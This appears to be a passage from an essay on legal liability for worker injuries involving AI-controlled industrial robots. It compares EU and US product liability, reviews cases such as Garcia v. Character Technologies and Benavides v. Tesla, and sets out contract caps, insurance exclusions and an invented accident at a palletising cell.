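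Disclosure of evidence may help injured workers more than any other change. A worker has little chance of proving that version 4 of a model was worse than version 3 by examining the robot. Once the worker shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and update logs, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the worker shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

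These rules give firms a reason to keep good records, since a vendor that has tested each version can show the results. They could also discourage firms from looking for faults they would later have to disclose. The second effect seems weaker, because a firm with no test results will find it hard to rebut a presumption.

The directive lets people, but not businesses, claim for death, injury and damage to some private property. It does not cover property used only for work, so the plant must rely on contracts and insurance for a broken robot or lost production.

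### Why injured American workers sue suppliers

In the United States, workers' compensation pays for an injured employee's medical care and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the employee usually can't sue the employer, except in narrow cases such as deliberate harm. The benefits generally don't cover pain and suffering, so a seriously injured worker has good reason to sue someone else, which in a robot cell usually means the integrator and the equipment suppliers. Some European countries, including Germany, have similar limits on suing an employer.

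Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia Main, a car-parts plant in Michigan. In July 2015 she was working in one section of a robot line when, according to her husband's lawsuit, a robot from the next section entered hers and crushed her head. Safety doors should have kept the sections apart. In 2017 her husband sued five companies in federal court, including Prodomax, which had integrated the line, and the robot makers FANUC and Nachi. Her direct employer was not a defendant.

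Reported rulings up to 2021 dealt with the claims against Prodomax. The litigation seems to have ended without a published verdict on who was at fault, so it is better evidence of whom a family can sue than of who would win. The robots followed conventional programs, but a family could sue the same defendants if a general-purpose model had directed the robots.

### When a component supplier is liable

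American courts often limit the liability of component suppliers through the component-parts doctrine. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that courts may choose to follow, describes two situations in which a supplier is liable. In the first, a defect in the component itself causes the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product, and the integration creates a defect in the product that causes the harm.

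If a valve is sound but an engineer installs it in the wrong place, the valve maker is usually not liable. The reasoning behind the doctrine resembles Leveson's argument about valves, since a supplier with thousands of customers can't analyse every plant.

A model is harder to fit into these categories. If it often mistakes crouching people for sacks in clear images, a worker could argue that the model itself is defective. If it fails only in low sun behind shiny film, the developer could answer that the vendor chose how to use it and the plant chose the lighting. The worker might then have to prove that the developer took a substantial part in integrating the model, for example by sending engineers to adapt it for palletising.

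The doctrine therefore gives a developer a legal reason to stay away from the site. An engineer who helps a vendor test for glare might prevent an injury, but that help could also be evidence of the developer's participation if one happens anyway. A developer that only sells access to a model avoids this risk but learns less about how the model fails.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known attempt to apply the doctrine to a general model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide in 2024. She also sued Google, alleging that Google had helped build its language technology into the app. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the component claim against Google to continue because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in the integration.

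At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had taken part or was liable. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, and no jury decided the component claim. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that a judge was willing to treat a language model as a component.

Judge Conway also allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas the app expressed. This distinction could matter for a maintenance assistant that displays the wrong isolation procedure. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia. The court treated the book's information as ideas rather than a product, and contrasted it with aeronautical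 charts, which other courts had treated as products. A technician who relied on an assistant would want to argue that it is more like a chart.

### Sharing fault with a supervisor

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a driver who was supposed to supervise an automated system. In April 2019, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator.

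In August 2025 a jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the award may still change.

The verdict shows that a company can be liable even when a jury thinks the supervisor was mostly to blame. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and prosecutors did not charge Uber. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Tempe case was criminal and the verdict came from a claim for money. A firm that relies on a supervisor as its last safeguard should still expect a jury to ask whether that was reasonable.

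The Tesla case also showed why access to evidence matters. Tesla said it could not find important data that the car had sent it after the crash, but an expert for the victims recovered the data from the car's computer. A worker hurt by a hosted model might have no such computer to examine, because the records could exist only on the vendor's and developer's servers.

### Contracts and insurance

Developers limit their responsibility further through contracts. Google Cloud's standard terms have long barred customers from using its services where a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or environmental damage. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including safety components of products, without human review. Google DeepMind's warning against safety-critical use of Gemini Robotics ER 2 has a similar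 effect.

Use restrictions in a developer's terms can protect people if they keep an unsuitable model out of a safety function. They can also shift responsibility without changing anything at the plant. If a developer promotes a model for factory robots but its terms exclude uses that could injure somebody, the integrator has to work out which factory robots the terms allow. It would be more useful for the developer to state which protective equipment it expects and which tests the model has passed.

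Many standard contracts cap the developer's total liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous year. Developers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims against a customer, but these mainly concern copyright and other intellectual property. Such an indemnity would help if a maintenance assistant copied a protected manual, but not if a technician was injured following the copied procedure. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

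In the EU, a contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the directive, though it can affect how firms divide the cost afterwards. A manufacturer may agree not to recover its losses from a very small software supplier. This helps start-ups sell to large manufacturers but removes one financial reason for start-ups to test their software.

Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions define generative AI broadly, as trained systems that can create content or responses. A model that writes maintenance instructions clearly fits this definition. A model that sends target positions to an arm might also fit, and an integrator should settle this with the insurer before an accident.

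Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI system performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such a policy needs a recorded baseline, so it gives customers a reason to test their systems. If the assessment measured only accuracy, customers would have less reason to look for hazards.

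### One injury under both systems

In this invented example, an integrator installs a palletising cell at the fruit packer in 2027. The vendor later releases a model update that sometimes swings the arm 40 centimetres past the edge of the pallet. Under the commissioning manual, the plant should repeat a test with a dummy at the fence after every update. The plant is behind on its orders and skips the test, which would have revealed the fault within an hour. A week later, the arm breaks the wrist of a worker who is leaning over the fence to free some film. The worker's losses are 400,000 euros or dollars.

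In the EU, the worker could claim the full amount from the integrator, which made the cell and agreed to the updates, or from the vendor, which supplied the faulty software. The developer could also be liable if the error came from its model rather than the vendor's changes. The plant's failure to test would not reduce what these firms owe the worker. The plant would not be liable under the directive unless it had become a manufacturer, for example by substantially modifying the cell. Its other obligations would come from national law on employers and accident insurance.

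Contracts would then largely determine how the firms divide the compensation. Suppose the integrator pays the worker €400,000, and contracts cap the vendor's liability to the integrator at €100,000 and the developer's liability to the vendor at €60,000. If both caps hold and each firm recovers the maximum, the integrator bears €300,000, three-quarters of the total, even though it neither wrote the update nor skipped the test. The vendor bears €40,000 and the developer €60,000.

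In the United States, the worker would first receive workers' compensation and could then sue the integrator and the vendor. Suppose a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the vendor, 20% to the integrator and 40% to the plant. State laws differ in how they treat the plant's share. The table simplifies them into two types, leaves out legal fees and assumes that the worker repays the compensation insurer in full.

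| Place | Paid by the integrator and vendor | Worker's total after repaying the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the new directive | 400,000 between them, before any recovery from the developer | 400,000 |
| US state where suppliers must cover the plant's share | 400,000 between them | 400,000 |
| US state where each supplier pays only its own share | 160,000 from the vendor and 80,000 from the integrator | 240,000 |

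In all three cases the plant pays little or nothing towards the final award, even though it skipped the test. It may face higher insurance premiums or a fine from a safety regulator. The suppliers might owe nothing if a court decided that the missing test was the only real cause, but that decision seems unlikely because the vendor's update moved the arm to where the worker was standing.

### Whether the firms that pay can verify

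In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. After the update, that was the plant. Suppose the dummy test costs €500 in lost production, and skipping it creates a 1 in 500 chance of a €400,000 injury. The expected loss is

400,000 ÷ 500 = €800

so the test is worth doing. But if the plant expects to bear only 10% of the loss through higher premiums, the test saves it €80 and costs it €500. A manager who looked only at the plant's own costs would skip it.

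The integrator and vendor bear most of the remaining €720. They can't run the test remotely, but they can make it hard to skip. The vendor could keep each new version inactive until the plant uploads a passing result from the dummy test, or offer a discount that covers the lost production. The integrator could insist on this arrangement before agreeing to automatic updates. Liability can encourage verification even when it falls on an off-site firm, provided that firm controls the update.

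This works less well for changes that don't involve the vendor. When the fruit packer installed its wrapping machine, the vendor had no new software to hold back. Product liability gives a plant little reason to repeat its tests after such a change, unless the change is large enough to make the plant a manufacturer. Duties on employers suit this problem better, so the omission of Article 26 from the coming machinery rules may matter more than the temporary delay. The Commission could reduce the gap by requiring manufacturers to specify which local changes call for new tests, though someone would still have to check that plants run them.

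The developer pays only €60,000 of the €400,000 in this example, although it is the only firm that can retrain the underlying model. Holding it fully liable for every site would make little sense, because it can't inspect 2,000 fences. It would be better suited to a narrower duty to test for errors that appear in clear images, disclose how the model fails, and warn customers before an update. The amended Article 25 comes close to this with its rules on known failures and access for testing. However, it doesn't apply directly to machinery, and a developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by forbidding high-risk use.
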